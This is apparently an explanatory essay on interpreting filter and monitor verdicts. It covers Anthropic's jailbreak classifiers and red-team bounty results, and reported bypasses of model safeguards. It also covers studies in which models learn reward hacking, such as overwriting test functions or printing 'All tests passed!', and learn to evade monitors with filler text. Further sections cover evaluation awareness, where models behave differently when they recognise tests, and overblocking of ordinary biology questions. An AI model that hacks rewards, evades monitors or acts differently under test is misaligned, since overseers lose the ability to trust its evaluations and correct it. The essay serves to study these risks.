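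Honest developers test their files too, because a false alarm on a new release can lose them customers, so an upload shortly before release is only weak evidence of bad intent. The sellers stood out because they signed other people's programs, and because one person controlled certificates in the names of several unrelated companies. Even this can be innocent, for example if an IT contractor signs a standard tool for several clients. Sawabe and colleagues don't report how many honest uploads fit the same description, so although their method's catch rate is promising, its false alarm rate is unknown.

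## What does it mean when a request passes a jailbreak classifier?

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that an AI model gives help it is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Jailbreak classifiers are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for such attempts. Malware authors can run antivirus scanners in private, but a jailbreak classifier normally runs on the AI company's servers. Anyone who wants to test it has to send it requests, and the company can keep a record of them that reveals far more about the user than the result for any one request.

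### A cheap check and an expensive one

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic described its current filter design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The filter is meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for it from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the filter should allow and block.

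The first stage is a linear probe, a formula that adds up, with different weights, the numbers inside the AI model as it processes a conversation. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing and can check all traffic. It updates its score as the model writes, and averages over recent words so that one suspicious word isn't enough to trigger it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage, a small language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The filter then combines the two scores:

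final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second-stage score

Both scores are on a log-odds scale, where zero means harm is as likely as not and negative numbers mean it is less likely. If the threshold for blocking were zero, an exchange with +2 from the probe and −3 from the second stage would have a combined score of −0.25 and pass. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users.

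Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month ending on 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the filter scored traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 1 in 2,000. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

The 2025 version had a refusal rate of 0.38%, according to its developers. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own implementation of the old design, so the new design accounts for only part of the improvement.

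They also paid people to attack each version. Participants had to find a single strategy that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
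| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. The trend is encouraging, but one vulnerability is a small number to judge by. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it were no better than the two-stage version without a probe, the chance of one or none would be about 50%. The results therefore can't show whether the probe made the filter harder to beat, though the probe certainly made the filter cheaper to run.

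### What one pass is worth

The January 2026 filter passes 99.95% of queries, so a single pass would be almost no evidence of an attack even if every attack got through. How much a pass should reassure us depends on how often the filter misses adaptive attackers.

Jailbreak classifiers are usually tested on stored attacks. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (paid attempts to break a system) and found that their best probe, working alone, missed about 1.4% of the attacks. At that rate, a pass divides the odds that a request is an attack by about 70. Adding a second classifier lowered the miss rate further. The researchers left out anyone whose attempts had served as training data, so the test was fair in that respect, but the people who wrote the attacks had been trying to beat other filters.

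An attacker who has found a high-risk strategy against the filter itself gets answers to at least six of the eight questions. That corresponds to a miss rate of at least 75%, more than 50 times the rate on stored attacks. At that miss rate, a pass divides the odds that a request is an attack by at most 1.3. The comparison is rough because there were only eight questions and the attackers could retry.

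The figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts measures how hard it is to find a jailbreak strategy, so it isn't a miss rate either. Whoever finds a strategy can reuse or share it.

A long search by paid attackers can also miss what more skilled attackers find. In the 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without a probe, no participant found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a field, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

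The same gap between known and new attacks appeared after Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could do everything it had unlocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. That result shows that Anthropic fixed the known problem, but it doesn't measure how often the next technique will pass. The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

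### Subjects where most honest requests fail

Fable 5 blocks far more than 0.05% of requests because Anthropic gave it a wide "safety margin", so the filter also stops requests that are probably harmless. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this would affect less than 5% of sessions. Even if all of those sessions came from honest users, a pass could raise the odds of an attack by only about 5%.

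That average hides large differences between subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. If only one honest biology question in ten passed, a pass could multiply the odds of attack by up to 10 among people asking about biology, but only if attackers had learned to get through much more often than ordinary students. Anthropic's post doesn't give separate pass rates for attackers and honest users, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

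In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. A cut of that size would lower the share of honest biology questions blocked in the example from 90% to 13.5%, and the limit from 10 to about 1.16. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still largely blocked, so the limit could remain high for professional biologists.

### Five blocks in twenty exchanges

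Suppose a user has 20 exchanges with a model and the filter blocks five of them. If the filter had a 0.05% chance of blocking each exchange of an honest user, independently of the others, the probability of exactly five blocks would be:

15,504 × 0.0005⁵ × 0.9995¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000000000005

This is about 5 in 10 trillion (15,504 is the number of ways to choose five exchanges out of 20). If the filter blocks a quarter of an attacker's exchanges, an attacker has about a 20% chance of exactly five blocks. If one user in 100,000 is also an attacker, the odds that a user with five blocks is an attacker are about 4 million to 1.

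A company that banned people based on this calculation would ban many honest users, because the calculation wrongly assumes that the filter is equally likely to block every honest user and that one block doesn't make another more likely.

Some people need to ask about dangerous subjects as part of legitimate work. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and bug bounties, though it accepts that these are part of security professionals' daily work. These activities differ from crime in who does them and with whose authorisation, and a classifier often can't tell that from a request.

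Suppose one honest user in 10,000 is a specialist of this kind, and the filter blocks a quarter of their exchanges too. A randomly chosen honest user then has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of getting five blocks in 20 exchanges, roughly 40 million times the earlier figure. There are ten specialists for every attacker, and the filter blocks both equally often, so a user with five blocks has a 1 in 11 chance of being an attacker.

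That is still about 9,000 times the original chance, so the history is very strong evidence, but 10 of the 11 people with that history are honest. The filter's overall refusal rate wouldn't reveal the problem. If specialists use the model as much as everybody else, their blocks account for only a twentieth of the 0.05% refusal rate.

Blocks can also come in runs for reasons unrelated to a person's job. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. A blocked request can trigger the filter again for as long as it stays in the conversation. A student who uploads one toxicology paper could therefore be blocked five times while asking five innocent questions. In the extreme case, where every exchange after the first block is also blocked, an honest user has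 about a 0.8% chance of at least five blocks in 20 exchanges. Blocks on different requests in separate conversations are much better evidence than the same number in a single conversation.

A real search for a jailbreak should produce many more than five blocks. In the tests of the January 2026 filter, participants made about 114 attempts an hour. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, so its discoverer would have made about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. Someone who looked only at the exchange that worked would see that it passed the filter, but not the attempts that came before it.

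### Reviewing the account

In an account-level review, a company looks at a user's requests together, along with what it knows about the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that began when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but staff investigated anyway, partly because a military research institute was supposed to do the research.

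The reviewers found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The company stresses that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. No single request would have revealed the network, and even after finding it, the reviewers couldn't establish what the research was for.

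Review can also catch activity in which no single request would justify a classifier block. Another case in the same report involved price enquiries, tender documents and searches for suppliers, each of which looked mundane. Read together with the user's own briefings, they showed an effort to get around European trade controls.

Reviewers who know who sent a message can explain most alarms before reading it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and the setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging of suspicious exchanges.

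Anthropic later had a Claude model scan all 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the scan was itself a filter, so it is less reassuring about contractors who knew how to disguise their requests.

A review needs records. Users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Some independent testers withheld their private test questions for this reason.

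Reviewing accounts one at a time also fails when an attacker spreads a campaign over many of them. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that monitors of this kind caught essentially none of these campaigns. The best monitor that pooled accounts caught 86–100% of naive campaigns and 50–96% of those padded with ordinary requests.

### Between a pass and a block

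A filter can also do something between approving and refusing a request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system usually passes it to a weaker model, Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Honest users still get an answer, so false alarms do less harm and Anthropic can tolerate more of them. Attackers get less capable help. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude, but the classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models. Rerouting doesn't restrict other companies' models, though. The platform in the May case had started using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

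Users see a notice when the switch happens, so attackers can tell whether the filter caught each attempt, much as airline passengers could tell from a bag search that the profiling system had selected them. For requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic originally planned to limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, by methods such as altering the prompt, according to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This would have made the filter harder to test, but honest researchers could not have told whether a poor answer came from the model or the safeguard. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic dropped the plan the day after launch, following an outcry, and made these switches visible too.

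Another option is to make repeated attempts expensive. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered, in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to requests about biology, copying the model and developing advanced language models, where the company considers its false alarm rates lowest. Someone who needs thousands of attempts pays for most of them, while an honest user pays for an occasional false alarm. The charge won't deter attackers who use stolen accounts, as some of the criminals in Anthropic's misuse report did.

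Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved biologists and security professionals more permissive safeguards. These could help separate the specialists from the attackers in the example of five blocks. If 80% of specialists and 10% of attackers got verified, and their block rates stayed the same, a verified user with five blocks would have about a 1% chance of being an attacker. For an unverified user, the chance would rise from 9% to 31%. As with website seals, the benefit depends on who gets approved, and it would disappear if attackers got verified as often as specialists.

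## Does a clean monitor score show that an AI model is behaving?

Paid attackers made 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's January 2026 filter. Training an AI model can produce attempts on a similar scale without any attacker. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers to many problems, and if a monitor's verdict is part of the score, every answer is also an attempt to pass the monitor. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning, and each of their longer runs used about 102,400 answers.

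Developers use monitors in training because models often learn reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the model could pass by overwriting the function meant to test its code. It learned to do this in all ten runs without a monitor.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

The obvious remedy is to subtract points whenever a monitor flags a hack. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking in a way the monitor misses, and training reinforces whichever earns more points.

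In the coding task, code that runs earns 0.5 points and code that passes the tests earns another 3. Suppose a flag costs 3 points, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts. Honest attempts solve the problem about 35% of the time, so the average scores are:

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward on average here, as Wong and colleagues point out. But if the model finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, hacking earns more again. The monitor's average catch rate in an earlier test then matters little, because training will make that kind of hack more common.

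*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) was the first to show clearly that penalising what a monitor flags can remove the visible evidence of hacking faster than the hacking itself. The monitor read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A falling monitor score can therefore mean that the model has stopped hacking, or only that it has stopped writing about it.

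### The same score from very different runs

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that training runs could end with the same clean score but very different behavior. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing one visible test per problem. For example, if a problem asked for a function that doubles a number, and the test checked that doubling 3 gives 6, the model could earn the reward with a function that always returns 6. Zhou and Tao counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of the hidden tests, which did not affect the reward.

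They trained models against three monitors:

- a probe, which calculates a score from the numbers inside the model
- a five-cut monitor, which interrupts the model's reasoning at five points, makes it answer immediately and checks how often that answer matches the final one
- a one-cut monitor, which does the same only once, a quarter of the way through

The last two rely on a model being able to copy an answer from the visible test without any reasoning. If the model settles on its answer very early, it may be hacking.

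All three monitors had passed the same check on 256 stored answers, half of them hacks. Given a random hack and a random non-hack, the probe would score the hack as more suspicious 77.5% of the time, the five-cut monitor 75.1% and the one-cut monitor 73.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the answers, did so only 50.5% of the time, so Zhou and Tao didn't train against it.

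Each monitor was used in three training runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting point and the random choices made during training. The table shows the share of answers that were hacks at the end of training. Without a monitor, that share was 98.4%.

| Monitor in training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| Five-cut | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
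| One-cut | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |

The median suspicion score was zero in all six runs with the cut monitors. Three of those runs ended with 9–16% hacking and three with 88–94%. If we treat each run as an item and a median of zero as a pass, every run passed, good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Six runs are far too few to estimate that ratio well, but they show that a model can hack almost constantly and still get a median score of zero.

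The mean score didn't help either. For the one-cut monitor, it was 0.020 in the run with 93% hacking and 0.127 and 0.154 in the two better runs. A developer who picked the run with the lowest mean score would have picked the worst model. Three runs are too few to show that lower scores go with more hacking, since the worst run would have the lowest mean by chance a third of the time.

The hacking models had learned to start their answers with filler. In one run with the five-cut monitor, all 128 answers that Zhou and Tao sampled began with a promise to read the test cases carefully. Of these, 120 were hacks, and 119 of the hacks wrote the visible test's answer into the code. The model didn't settle on that answer until after the early cuts, so the monitor found nothing suspicious.

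The penalty made this easy. The model answered each problem eight times, and training penalised only the answers that settled earlier than the average of the eight. If all eight settled equally late, none was penalised.

The probe failed for a different reason. Zhou and Tao had checked it on the model's internal state at the end of the code. During training, however, the software added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and applied the probe after that text. In that position, the probe's score was practically zero from the first recorded step, whatever the model did, so the model didn't need to learn to evade it.

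These results come from one fairly small model, one kind of task and three runs per monitor, so they don't show how often such training fails or which of the cut monitors is better. The model hacked even in the better runs, and Zhou and Tao don't claim that the rate would have stayed at 9–16% with more training. The hidden tests were needed to tell the better runs from the worse ones.

### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

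A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work during training, which depends on whether the model can learn to exploit the monitor's errors. Wong and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except when it was flipped at random. The artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Their errors were random, so there was no pattern for the model to learn and exploit.

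Real monitors made predictable errors. One monitor, a larger language model that judged each answer, was more likely to miss a hack that came with an explanation. The share of hacks with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% in training against this judge. The share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%, and some printed "All tests passed!".

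The same tricks worked on other judges. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. A judge kept out of training is therefore a less independent check than one might hope, at least if it shares the other judges' weaknesses.

More capable judges held up better when the model was trained against them, although all four had been about equally accurate on stored answers. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against the weaker Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before deciding helped one judge and made the other worse.

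A probe lost accuracy similarly on another task, in which the model wrote short biographies and could earn points by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged as the model learned. If it also flagged 5% of honest answers, the rate its developers had aimed for, the likelihood ratio of a pass rose from about 0.34 to 0.74. A pass was still slightly reassuring, but much less than the probe's results on its training data suggested.

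A model can also learn to evade a monitor without hacking more. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the coding task, then used it in seven new runs. The probe kept hacking down, but the models' internal states also shifted in ways that lowered its scores. Part of the drop in scores therefore came from evasion, even though the models' behavior did improve.

### When penalties do make a model honest

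Penalties can also produce honest models. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained models against probes and mapped which settings led to honesty and which to evasion. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended on the quality of the detector, the size of the penalty, and how strongly training constrained the model to stay close to its original behavior. Models became honest when the penalty and the constraint were both strong enough. Zhou and Tao used a weak constraint, a setting where hacking and evasion were already known to be common, so their results show what can go wrong rather than what usually happens.

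Wong and colleagues agree that a weak penalty doesn't stop hacking, but they also found risks in a strong one. When they doubled the usual weight of a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. The changes that worked best were a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. On the biography task, an ordinary judge didn't reduce hacking, but a judge with these changes cut it by 86 percentage points, almost eliminating it.

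Developers may also be able to repair a model that has already learned to hide its hacking. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a model that had learned to hack programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. They then rewarded it for reasoning that was informative about its answer. The reward was higher if an answer was much more probable after the reasoning that led to it than after other reasoning the model had written for the same problem. This second round of training didn't use the monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to evade.

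The full method also penalises the model if the same reasoning leads to different answers than before. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words stand for particular answers. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the odds rule to the average rates that Anwar and colleagues report.

| Model | Hacks among all answers | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Hacks among passed answers |
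|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.02 | 86.5% |
| Retrained, no constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.57 | 6.4% |
| Retrained, full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.65 | 19.1% |

Before the retraining, the monitor flagged a smaller share of hacks than of other answers. This is a reversal, but a pass raised the probability of a hack by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

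Without the constraint, the monitor's recall, or catch rate, rose from 1.4% to 54.5%, but with 20.1% false alarms. That version of the model hacked least but correctly solved only 20.7% of the problems, and results varied widely between runs. With the full method, the model correctly solved 48.6% and the monitor raised few false alarms, but it missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

Most of the improvement came from changes in the model's behavior. The full method cut the odds that an answer was a hack by a factor of about 17 before the monitor judged anything, and a pass from the monitor then cut them by a further factor of only 1.5. Anwar and colleagues found that the model had mostly shifted to reasoning that led to correct code, rather than to describing the same hacks openly. They studied models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, so the method may work less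 well on problems that arise on their own.

### Tests that every model passes

Developers also test finished models before releasing them. Such a test is a filter on whole models, and a model passes if it behaves well throughout. A misaligned model, one with goals its developers would reject, corresponds to an attack, and an aligned model corresponds to an honest item. If both kinds behave well in the test, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a pass is almost no evidence about which kind the model is. A pass can be evidence of misalignment only if some aligned models fail.

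That can happen over a long series of tests. Suppose an aligned model passes each of 100 independent tests with a probability of 99%, failing now and then through confusion or bad luck. Its chance of passing all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A careful deceiver, meaning a misaligned model that recognises every test and never slips, would always pass. A spotless record therefore multiplies the odds that a model is a careful deceiver rather than aligned by at most 1 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.7. An initial 1% chance would rise to about 2.7%.

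The record could still be reassuring overall, because it rules out careless models. Suppose that of every 100 models, 90 are aligned, nine are misaligned but careless, and one is a careful deceiver. If the careless ones pass each test 90% of the time, almost none will pass all 100 tests. A spotless record then lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 3%, although nearly all the misaligned models that remain are careful deceivers. The record would raise the chance of misalignment only if careful deceivers made up more than about 37% of all misaligned models.

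The figure of 2.7 also depends on the failures being independent. If nine in ten aligned models never fail and the rest fail one test in ten, aligned models still pass 99% of tests on average. But about 90% of them pass every test, so the limit falls from 2.7 to 1.1.

### How often do models recognise a test?

An AI that could choose when to misbehave would do so when it expected to pass. To do that, it would have to tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. There is now plenty of evidence that models have this ability to some degree.

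In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described how quickly models had begun to suspect they were being tested. His team first saw a model say unprompted that it might be in a test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in about 1–2% of cases. In a later study with OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. The later version often searched the files it could access for the program that would grade it.

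In another experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed every training example that mentioned being tested, but such mentions still became more common during training. Hobbhahn also cited the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. Mentions of tests increased during that model's training too, and reached about the same level as in Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure.

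Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by how often it mentions being tested in its reasoning, which misses any recognition it doesn't put into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared that model with its predecessor.

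| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The first row suggests that the newer model was more aware of tests, although the second row alone would suggest the opposite. The first row is also an imperfect measure, because a model might realise it is in a test only when asked. UK AISI found a similar pattern in an earlier technical report. A preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked.

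Outsiders may see even fewer of these mentions, because some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of the full reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Other studies have examined directly whether models can recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models read records of AI conversations and distinguished tests from real use well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal states of six open models. A probe could separate test questions from ordinary conversations in all six, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Whether a model mentioned a test was almost unrelated to the probe's score for the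 same question.

This has already affected safety assessments. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one of Anthropic's leading models because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Fewer mentions alone would not have made the results reliable, because the rate of mentions fell between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 while recognition of tests rose.

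### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model that recognizes a test may still be sincere, just as someone who drives carefully past a speed camera may drive that way everywhere. We would expect both an aligned model and a careful deceiver to behave well in a test they recognize. To tell them apart, researchers have to change how aware the model is that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes.

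Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn describes one in which researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, and covert behavior, such as withholding or misreporting information, became more common. When they inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had none, it became less common. Both effects were statistically significant but partial. Anthropic also weakened features in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

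Test awareness can make a model behave more safely or less safely. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, increased and reduced test awareness in several open models and found that the effect on safety differed between models. They note that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The kind of test the model thinks it is in also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought someone was testing its limits.

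Other results favor the sincere explanation. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which adding or removing mentions of tests had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt experiments that alter a model's internal activity. They identified 5,000 neurons (individual units of the network) linked to mentions of tests. When they held these neurons at their usual level in QwQ-32B, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests.

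The missing mentions of being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. Many of the same neurons also contributed directly to refusing, and when Feng and colleagues preserved that contribution, about half of the fall disappeared. At least part of the fall was therefore a side effect of the method, not a sign that the model had been refusing because it knew it was in a test. The rest could still come from test awareness that the model didn't state.

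Removing mentions of tests from a model's reasoning doesn't always stop it from behaving differently during tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that researchers had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detectable mention of tests from the models' reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between tests and ordinary use remained in one model and 65 points in another. Because these models were trained to behave differently, the result shows that a model can recognize a test and act on it without mentioning it, but not that ordinary models do so.

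The experiments show that awareness of being tested can change behavior in some models, but they don't show how much of any particular model's good behavior depends on it. If a deceiver behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its record depends on how many tests it fails to recognize. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of those. The table compares its chance of a spotless record over 100 tests with the aligned model's 37%.

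| Tests the deceiver doesn't recognise | Its chance of a spotless record | Likelihood ratio of a spotless record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.014 |

It takes at least ten unrecognised tests for a clean record to stop being evidence that the model is a deceiver. With 50, a clean record divides the odds that it is one by about 70, so a test series can be useful even if the model recognises half of it. But a deceiver that misbehaved in only 1% of unrecognised tests would pass them as often as an aligned model does, so the results could not distinguish the two even if the deceiver never recognised a test.

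Testers would also need to know which tests the model had failed to recognise, and they don't yet have a reliable way to find out. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal state, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. None consistently did better than chance, even though the model relied on conspicuous clues.

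## Does an unusually clean or narrow pass show intent?

A filter's score can contain information that its verdict leaves out. Suppose a mail filter blocks every message that scores 5 or more out of 10, and two messages pass, one with 0.1 and the other with 4.9. A suspicious reader could distrust either, the first because it looks too good to be true and the second because it only just got through. Whether the suspicion is justified depends on how common that score is among attacks and among honest items:

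likelihood ratio at a score = density of attacks at that score ÷ density of honest items at that score

The density of a group at a score is the share of the group in a narrow band around that score, divided by the width of the band. The width cancels when we divide one density by the other, so we can simply compare shares. The counts in this table are invented:

| Score | Honest items | Naive attacks | Attackers who stop once they pass | Attackers who go as low as they can |
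|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 | 950 |
| 1 to 2 | 25,000 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 to 3 | 10,000 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 3,000 | 2 | 80 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 1,000 | 4 | 890 | 1 |
| 5 or more (blocked) | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both kinds of adaptive attacker pass 99% of the time, as honest messages do, so a pass alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds of attack. The score can change them. If attackers stop as soon as they pass, 89% of their messages pass narrowly, with scores between 4 and 5, compared with only 1% of honest messages. A narrow pass then multiplies the odds of attack by 89, and a score under 1 divides them by 600. If attackers instead make their messages as clean as they can, a narrow pass divides the odds by 10, and a score under 1 multiplies them by about 1.6.

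The clean score is much weaker evidence than the narrow one because most honest messages are clean too. The ratio can now be at most 1 divided by the share of honest items with that score, which is 100 for the narrow band and 1.67 for the clean one. An unusually clean result is therefore strong evidence only if few honest items are that clean.

An attacker who knows the threshold has a reason to stop there if each further change weakens the attack, for instance by making an advertisement harder to understand. An attacker who doesn't know it may aim for a much lower score to be safe. Training can also push scores down without anyone planning it, as it did in Zhou and Tao's experiment. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect can't tell whether a score of 4.5 is evidence for or against an attack.

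### Ten witnesses who all agree

A series of approvals can also be suspiciously consistent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated when unanimous evidence should lower our confidence. In their model, each test makes independent errors, but there is also a small chance that something has gone wrong with all of them at once.

Gunn and colleagues use the example of an identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of people. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses failed to pick the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, they still picked somebody 80% of the time. If those mistakes are spread evenly across a line of six, an innocent suspect has about a 13.3% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then suppose that a few parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and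 that each witness in a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent at the start, and *f* is the share of parades that are biased, the odds of guilt after *n* witnesses have all picked the suspect are:

[(1 − f) × 0.52ⁿ + f × 0.9ⁿ] ÷ [(1 − f) × 0.133ⁿ + f × 0.9ⁿ]

This gives the following chances of guilt:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No biased parades | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
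|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

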